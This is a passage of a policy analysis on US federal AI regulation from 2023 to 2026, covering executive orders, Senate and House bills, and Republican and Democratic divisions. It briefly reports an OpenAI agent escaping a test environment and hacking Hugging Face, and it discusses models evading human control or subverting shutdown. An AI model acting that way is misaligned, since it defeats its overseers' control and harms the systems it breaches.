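In the roadmap's introduction, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four called themselves, also acknowledged "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios." They wrote that "AI has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons" and asked committees to consider the recommendations of two national commissions. They supported emergency funding for agencies to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might worsen.

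The senators offered less on loss of control. In the nearest passage, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), they noted that experts did not agree on a definition and asked committees to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks" before devising a policy. They also wanted a framework for deciding when government should require tests before a model's release. They wrote that companies should not release systems that fail industry standards, but proposed no penalty for releasing them.

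The four senators endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation, but they named no agency to oversee frontier AI and no threshold at which oversight would begin. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that they had left most of the work on a bill to the committees. The Future of Life Institute warned that this could delay legislation until it was too late to be effective.

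Schumer's group had a practical reason for the choice, since AI falls under many committees whose chairs could block a bill written without them. Caution about AGI was also defensible when experts couldn't agree on what it was. But a senator could endorse the whole roadmap without deciding whether catastrophic risk justified any new duty on developers.

### Biden's executive order

Biden acted without Congress while the forums were still under way. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on subjects from civil rights and jobs to privacy and the screening of DNA orders, but its main rule for AI developers was much narrower.

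That rule applied to "dual-use foundation models," meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition's examples were helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, so it covered both biological misuse and loss of control. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train such models, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself.

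Regulators can't test a model before it exists, so Biden used computing power as a provisional stand-in for danger. The reporting duty began when a developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Researchers commonly estimate that number with a simple formula:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A model with 1 trillion parameters (its adjustable internal values) trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) would just cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, at about 1.02 × 10²⁶. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at roughly a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days at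 full speed.

Critics of compute thresholds argued that better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Supporters replied that developers know before training starts how many operations a model will use, and that a high threshold exempts small companies.

A president cannot create new law by executive order, so Biden needed an existing statute that let him demand information from companies. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies for national defense. He used it only to collect information and did not claim the power to license models or block their release.

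The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, objected even to this reporting duty. It argued that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden had stretched it into a general power to regulate AI. Someone who considers AI dangerous and favors the reporting duty could still think that Congress should have to pass it. Defenders could answer that the statute defines national defense broadly enough to include a model that helps people build weapons. No court had settled the question when Trump revoked the order.

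### The Romney group and the House task force

The most direct attempt in Congress to address these risks came from Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. On April 16, 2024, a month before the roadmap appeared, they sent Schumer's group a letter and a framework limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. They conceded in the letter that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a tool that would gather it in one place for people without expertise (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

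Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King borrowed Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for their framework. It would cover models above that threshold that were general-purpose or that their developers intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. In December, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them in turning the framework into a bill. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, describes the bill's terms.

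| | Executive order 14110 (October 2023) | Framework (April 2024) | Bill (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons | The framework's four, plus radiological weapons |
| Before a model's release | Reports to government, but no approval needed | A license, with tiers for how widely the developer may share the model | A review of up to 90 days, with approval presumed |
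| Large computing facilities | Owners report them | Sellers report large purchases and vet customers | Data centers report owner and location; cloud companies vet foreign customers |
| Overseer | Commerce Department | Four options, no choice made | A new office in the Commerce Department |

The presumption of approval made the bill easier on developers than the license proposed in April. The senators had consulted industry in between, and they named the bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Romney had warned of risks to national security "and our humanity at large" in the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, but in December he spoke only of national security.

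Neither version included loss of control. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the danger, asked the senators to add it. MIRI argued that an AI system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well. The only provision in the bill that left room for this concern required the new office to study future AI risks. Still, MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the bill would guard against both "misuse and misalignment." In their announcement, the sponsors mentioned misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals.

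The bill had almost no chance of passing. Its official text, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), is dated December 19, two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired. The American Institute of Physics page *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Romney presented it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration.

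In February 2024, House leaders of both parties created a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it, and Ted Lieu was his Democratic co-chair. Their December 2024 report contained 89 recommendations. The members preferred to proceed in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, much as IBM had urged in 2023. They found limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI could do. The report had chapters on agriculture and small business but none on loss of control.

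The task force is good evidence that Republicans and Democrats could agree on much about AI. They reached agreement partly by leaving out a licensing system and postponing other hard choices, including how far federal law should override state law.

### How the order became a party marker

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed his order, Trump told supporters in Iowa that he would cancel it on his first day in office. He linked the promise to stopping the use of AI to censor Americans. Republicans repeated the pledge in their July 2024 platform, calling the order dangerous and accusing Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas." They said they instead supported AI development based on free speech and human flourishing.

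The platform did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its complaint about left-wing ideas fits the order's provisions on equity and civil rights far better than the duty to report weapons tests. But repealing the whole order would also end the reporting duty, so Republicans who wanted to keep that duty now had to defend something their presidential candidate had promised to abolish.

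Trump carried out the promise on January 20, 2025, through executive order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order also canceled dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later Trump signed executive order 14179, which directed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and undo any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He was still citing order 14179 in December 2025, at the start of the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

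Vice President JD Vance explained the new position to foreign governments on February 11, 2025, at a summit in Paris. The summits had begun in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

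Vance had made the same argument about large companies as a senator from Ohio, at a hearing in July 2024, days before Trump chose him as his running mate. It is a serious objection to licensing, and the Romney group had also warned in its letter against rules that keep out newcomers. But the industry was divided in 2023, when OpenAI asked for licenses and IBM, a much larger company, argued against a new agency.

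### Why did the bipartisanship fade?

Trump's opposition to Biden explains the revocation well. He promised it within weeks of the order's signing, the Republican platform attacked Biden by name, and he revoked the order along with dozens of others unrelated to AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in an AI order Trump signed in June 2026 resemble those in Biden's, although its oversight of frontier models is voluntary. Trump apparently accepted some of the content once it no longer came from Biden. But he left in place for six months an order on building AI data centers on federal land, which Biden had signed a week before the revocation, so he seems to have cared about what the orders did as well as who had signed them.

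The repeal pledge probably did not originate with the technology donors who moved to Trump in 2024, whom some critics blame for it. Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support in July 2024, seven months after Trump's speech in Iowa and after the party had drafted its platform. Donors more plausibly influenced what came afterwards. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump that June, became the White House adviser on AI. But the donors did not all want the same AI policy. Musk, who spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Andreessen's firm opposed.

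The effect of competition with China is harder to isolate because politicians cited it both for and against strict rules. When Graham called for licenses, he also argued that an international body would never work without dealing with Chinese research. The Romney group wanted safeguards and dominance in a single bill. In 2023 and 2024, then, politicians could fear China and still support strict rules. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, which strengthened Vance's case for speed three weeks later. But the release cannot explain the repeal, which Trump had promised more than a year before.

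Schumer had accused Senate Republicans of walking away from negotiations, but Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, put part of the blame on his closed forums. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Hickok and Rotenberg lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy and had objected to the closed meetings in June 2023, so they are also defending their earlier advice.

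Secrecy may have deprived Schumer of some public pressure, though his group published the participants' written statements. Blumenthal held his hearings in public and did not get a licensing law either. The YouGov poll of July 2023 on extinction suggests that the public was not hostile, but senators lacked evidence that many people would vote on the issue, and it is hard to know whether televised forums would have supplied it. The stalled bills that Hickok and Rotenberg list concerned elections, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data, so even a more open process might have produced laws on those subjects first.

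Bipartisan support for addressing catastrophic risks was also weaker to begin with than the number of joint events suggests. Only five senators, two of them Republicans, sponsored the Romney bill, and it did not cover loss of control. Many more had agreed that AI needed some kind of rules, without having to agree on which danger mattered or what developers would have to do about it. In January 2025, Romney left the Senate and Republicans took control of it, so Schumer no longer set the floor agenda and Blumenthal no longer set the subcommittee's.

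## Why are Republicans split?

From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so federal AI policy depended heavily on which Republicans won the argument within their party. The technology right (investors, executives and officials allied with the party) wants rapid AI development and few rules. The populist right (Republicans and friendly media figures) distrusts large technology companies. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Musk, Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on the technology side. It places Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, on the populist side.

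The two groups also had older quarrels, and some of the hostility to the White House's AI policy is directed at the people who wrote it. The activist Laura Loomer attacked Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser before Trump took office in 2025, and populists have long objected to the visas that bring foreign engineers to Silicon Valley.

### The race with China

The most common Republican argument against strict rules is that they would help China. On this view, rules slow developers and China will not accept the same ones, so American restraint would only transfer power to Beijing. The argument is older than ChatGPT. Cruz told a Senate hearing in 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia could have grave consequences for national security, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's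 officials wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits, and concluded that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape."

Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, adds a reason that has little to do with weapons. He told Roll Call that exporting American AI could help spread American values, and that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent.

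Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, accepts that AI is dangerous but argues for being first to develop it. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He said that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks." A month earlier, he had rejected a pause, saying other countries would keep building.

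One recent case supports him. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and gave it first to selected partners so they could strengthen their defenses. American firms might not have had that chance if a Chinese company had built the model.

Clayton's argument is weaker for loss of control. A country that builds a powerful hacking tool first can use its lead to prepare defenses. But if it is first to build a system it can't control, it is also the first to face the consequences, and its lead helps only if its engineers can solve the problem before they deploy the system. If competition leaves them less time to do that, winning the race could make the danger worse.

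Some Republicans doubt that talk of a race explains much. Blake Moore of Utah told a House hearing in January 2026 that the phrase had become commonplace, and worried that "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" His colleagues used it that month to argue for more coal production and for waiving environmental requirements at mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, used it to attack the administration for letting China buy some AI chips. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, which helps opposing interests draft legislation together, calls the race real but "incomplete" as an account of AI policy, and wants Congress to judge each proposal on its merits. The relevant test for a safety rule is how much delay it would cause. A 30-day review would delay developers far less than an open-ended pause, but politicians often use the same argument about China against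 both.

### Whether the harms are speculative and existing law is enough

A second argument is that predictions of catastrophe are guesses. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade," according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'*. On September 14 Trump responded to such warnings by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and comparing it to climate change. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more moderate. He said that Trump was rejecting a familiar pattern in which the media spin up a catastrophe, and that the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years," according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

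A conservative commentator generalized this in RedState's *Trump* (2026), arguing that people who predict doom on any subject are usually wrong. Past failures are a fair reason to doubt any particular date for the end of the world, but governments prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Johnson also chose the most extreme claim to rebut. By the time he spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident is far from human extinction, but it is a recorded case of an AI system doing something its operators did not intend.

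Some people who find the extinction warnings far-fetched do not oppose regulation. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist and critic of the industry, told Woolf that statistics applied to stored data cannot lead to existential risk, and that companies talk about doom because they need to raise trillions of dollars. Vice President Vance drew a different lesson from the companies' warnings, saying on September 14 that frontier developers begging for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse."

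Trump's third argument is that officials "already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI, and people injured by a product can sue its maker. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, who had been talking to its chatbot. Advocates of light regulation can argue that such laws apply to harm that has occurred and don't require Congress to forecast a technology it barely understands.

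The reply is that courts and prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Criminal law also usually requires proof that a person meant to do wrong. A prosecutor could charge a man who asked an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, but the case would be much harder if an AI agent broke in unprompted during a test. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state" but that AI still needed guardrails, above all for children.

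Libertarians also worry about what officials might do with new powers. When Trump set up a voluntary program in June 2026 for government testing of new models, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* noted that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its products, and that Anthropic had sued. Supporters of regulation can cite the same case to argue for a statute, because a law with fixed criteria and a right of appeal would give officials less room to punish a company they dislike.

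### What moves the populist right

Bannon's main complaint is about the people who run the AI companies. In a statement to Axios that The Journal reported on September 14, 2026, he called them "oligarchs" who had lied about the dangers of moving fast without guardrails, and said "they've put the nation and mankind in jeopardy." The reference to mankind suggests that he also fears a catastrophe. He was about to join Bernie Sanders at an event for "pro-human" AI when he made the statement. In mid-2025, when he helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, he complained that "tech bros" would escape regulation for a decade.

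Greene's objection was to federal power. In a November 2025 post quoted in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), she wrote, "States must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI." She added "and anything else," so her objection was not specific to AI. Her post helped people who wanted states to regulate frontier AI, but it is not evidence that she feared losing control of it.

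Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management, has paid more attention to loss of control over time. His questions in 2023 were mostly about elections and personal data. On September 9, 2026, he wrote to OpenAI for details of how its agent had got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, according to Rozen, a Reuters reporter. The request commits him to very little, and he has criticized technology companies for years, but it did concern an AI system acting outside its developer's control.

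Two House Republicans also responded to Coxon's warnings that week. Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote that "Congress cannot ignore the realities of AI," and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked Johnson to call a "special session on AI," but neither mentions a specific danger in the quoted remarks. Moran's concern is clearer from the June 2025 hearing on China, where he raised loss of control 15 months before Coxon's resignation drew attention to the subject. Luna's post shows only that she thought the matter urgent and was perhaps worried about loss of control.

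#### Religion and the human place in creation

Some conservative Christians object to the goal of the technology. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution. He traces the concern to the belief that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth. He told Woolf that, on this view, "we are not to be superseded by anything else." Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on *War Room*, calls AI development "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon." Allen wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against merging people with machines. He believes developers want to make first an image of the human mind and then something greater, "a de facto God."

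This objection differs from fear of loss of control, although both can lead people to oppose superintelligence. If engineers proved that a system far more intelligent than any person would always obey its operators and shut down when told, a safety researcher would be largely reassured, but Allen would still object because the engineers had built a rival to man. Safety tests and incident reports therefore do little to answer him, and he and a safety researcher may disagree over a bill that would permit superintelligence once developers can show that it is safe.

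Other religious critics want much less. In a May 2025 letter, a group of Christian ministers told the White House that they wanted AI "accelerating responsibly," not slowing down. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the letter, worried that people would stop thinking for themselves. He tells the pastors he trains that they may use AI to write an outline but not a sermon.

#### Children and workers

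Paxton said she entered the fight over state laws to protect children. She had been a teacher and school counselor for more than 20 years, and the moratorium threatened a child-protection law that the Texas legislature had just passed. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote to Republican leaders, praising "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but refusing to give up states' power to protect their citizens. None of these reasons depends on AI helping someone build a pathogen or escaping control.

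Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel in November 2025 that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, Sacks, represented an industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base." He said Trump needed to hear from families, religious Americans and workers.

Toscano's description of the base needs some qualification, because most Republicans who identified with MAGA in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll approved of Trump's handling of AI, even though a majority of all Republicans wanted more regulation. Many Republican voters apparently want more rules but don't blame Trump for their absence. Allen's explanation resembles the political science on party cues. He says people look to politicians for "social proof." In his account, Trump signals that technology executives are the good guys, while Greene and Senator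 Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee signal the opposite.

### What the administration has done

Trump's order of January 23, 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. They released the AI Action Plan on July 23, with more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to CIO Dive. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who signed its introduction, called it "our roadmap to victory." The plan recommended removing rules, but it also recommended research on controlling AI systems and federal testing of frontier models for national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government rather than to companies. Trump also barred federal agencies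 from buying AI with "partisan bias," which affects developers only if they want federal contracts. In December 2025 he signed a separate order against state AI laws.

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026 because the AI model Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws that it alarmed some federal officials (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House drafted an order on testing such models and invited executives to a signing in late May, but Trump called it off. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had spent the previous night pressing him to drop the order, and that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." Trump said he didn't want anything "to get in the way of that lead"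 over China (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*).

He signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, and the final version gives it up to 30. Under the order, agencies write classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then choose to let the government examine a covered model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this program to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

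Trump's order therefore added some oversight, but only for cyberattacks. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. A model that could help a novice make a virus would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking. Biden's 2023 order had covered all three dangers and made reporting compulsory.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, is broader. The companies promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text. Biosecurity monitoring addresses biological misuse,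 and the promise about unintended access covers part of the risk of losing control. Each company also agreed to set up an internal team to check its controls, work with an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still have some effect, because if a company publicly promises an audit and then skips it, critics, investors and perhaps a court can cite the broken promise. But a company can choose a friendly auditor and keep the results to itself.

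On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Researchers use superintelligence to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but Trump applies it to AI in general, including systems already on sale. He is therefore not clearly endorsing machines that surpass humanity when he says that America must lead the world in Super Intelligence. Still, he is giving presidential approval to the word for what Allen considers blasphemy, and the change of name could confuse debate over any bill that limits superintelligence in the narrower sense.

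On October 4 Trump named Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and prosecutor with no background in the technology industry. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

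| Measure | What the government must do | What AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Agencies pursue more than 90 policy actions | Nothing |
| Executive order (June 2, 2026) | Strengthen cyber defenses, build classified tests, design a voluntary program | Nothing, though they may submit models for up to 30 days |
| White House Accord (September 29, 2026) | Nothing | Keep a promise of internal checks, outside audits and board oversight, with no legal penalty |
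| Order on terminology (September 29, 2026) | Use the new term and propose a definition | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 4, 2026) | Report within 120 days | Nothing |

A month after Clayton's appointment, the Justice Department created a task force to work with him against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who exploit American AI, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. The task force fits Trump's view that existing law is enough, since prosecutors are looking for human wrongdoers.

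### Did the dissenters change policy?

The populists had their clearest success in Congress, where Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin helped deny the 2025 moratorium the Republican votes it needed. Blackburn dropped a compromise with Cruz after Bannon and others protested to her office. They stopped a policy the administration wanted, but Trump then pursued much the same aim through his December order.

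There is less sign that Bannon's allies influenced what Trump signed in 2026. Officials' alarm about Mythos led to the June order, and people from the technology right got the draft delayed. The reported pressure on Trump was to do less, and the final order shortened the review. The order imposed no duties on AI companies, which it probably would have done if Bannon's allies had been decisive.

The accord is the best candidate for a concession to Republican dissenters. Trump signed it 15 days after calling fears of AI a hoax, and it covers biosecurity and unintended behavior, which his June order left out. Republican dissent may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face attack, the approaching midterm elections and the companies themselves. Amodei had called for slower development, Altman and Musk had agreed, and their companies had little to lose by accepting a voluntary agreement. KUNR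 reported that even Sacks had come to support the idea of a slowdown, although he told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." An accord that leaves the companies to police themselves is closer to Sacks's position than to Bannon's.

The populists could claim a partial victory on personnel. Sacks gave up his White House post earlier in 2026, and Trump replaced him with someone from outside the industry. Trump also told the new force to work with religious organizations and public interest groups, which critics such as Toscano had wanted him to hear from. But Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and still advises Trump on AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also advises him on AI.

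Dissent has spread further among Republicans in Congress, although Rozen found that Democrats still led the calls for new rules in September 2026. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, was by then talking on television about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" and working on a bill with leaders of both parties. The administration has also left open the option of new laws or regulations. The accord's signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and Clayton could recommend doing so in his report, due around the start of February 2027.

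## Why do Democrats disagree about how far to go?

Most Democrats in Congress think it should regulate AI developers but disagree about how strictly, while Republicans disagree about whether it should regulate them at all. Some Democrats want outside experts to test powerful models before companies release them. Others want to stop companies from building the most powerful models. The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists licensing, liability, taxation and federal charters like those for banks among Democrats' disagreements.

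### The superintelligence ban

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways, and the bill would outlaw any system that meets either definition. The first covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

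By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they had narrowed their description of the first kind to AI that exceeds people "across most domains," according to their statement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The change matters because a system that merely matches people at many tasks may already exist. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

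Even the narrower definition would be hard for a regulator to measure. If a model outperformed lawyers, programmers and chemists but could not manage a small shop, officials would have to decide which domains count, and whether the model must beat an average adult or the best specialist. The definition based on disempowerment avoids that comparison, but testers would have to estimate a model's ability to overthrow a government without testing it directly.

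The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal regulator has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary how capable a system must be to count as advanced, although that threshold would determine which companies had to stop. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This would revive the licensing idea that senators of both parties discussed in 2023.

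A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these rules with advice from a board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier AI at every stage of development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would oversee its destruction. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

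Because a ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. That policy would not bind China or any other country.

Casar added that the bill would immediately halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons and AI that can replace people in developing new AI. It therefore covers both biological misuse and loss of control, which make up most of the sponsors' case for it.

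### The data center moratorium

Six months earlier, on March 25, 2026, Sanders had introduced a quite different bill, one that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. He had announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) applies to any facility that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and to facilities above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing.

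Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met seven conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The government would have to review and approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Local communities would have the power to reject them. Only the condition on product review mentions "the future of humanity," after the well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights.

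The moratorium would protect against loss of control only indirectly. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. Even if researchers found a reliable way to control AI, the moratorium would continue until Congress had settled electricity prices and union wages. Supporters could reply that training better models has required more and more computing power, and that inspectors can more easily confirm that a building site is empty than check what a computer program contains.

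The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called this a stopgap at best, and objected that the bill did not define "safe" or "effective" or offer a path to an international treaty. Sanders and Casar answered part of that criticism in September by making international agreements a goal.

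### Audits and liability

Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to regulate frontier AI without stopping its development. According to the National Law Review, the six principles in her framework include enforceable safety standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. None of these three would limit how capable a model may be. Their effect on biological misuse and loss of control would depend on what NIST decided to test. Audits could check whether a model helps novices make pathogens or resists being shut down, or they could focus on other concerns, such as privacy.

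Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer under federal law when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's records unprompted, the hospital could sue the developer. State laws would remain in force.

The draft fits biological misuse less well. If someone releases a virus that an AI model helped them make, that person commits the attack, and a court would have to decide whether the model's advice was unlawful. Like existing law, the draft would apply only after harm occurs, though the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful. Trahan also plans a bill that would have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They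 Take Control of Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | What AI developers would have to do | Could they build more powerful models? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Stop advanced development, then get federal approval before deployment | Not during the pause, and never superintelligence |
| Data center moratorium | Stop building and upgrading AI data centers | Yes, with the computing they already have |
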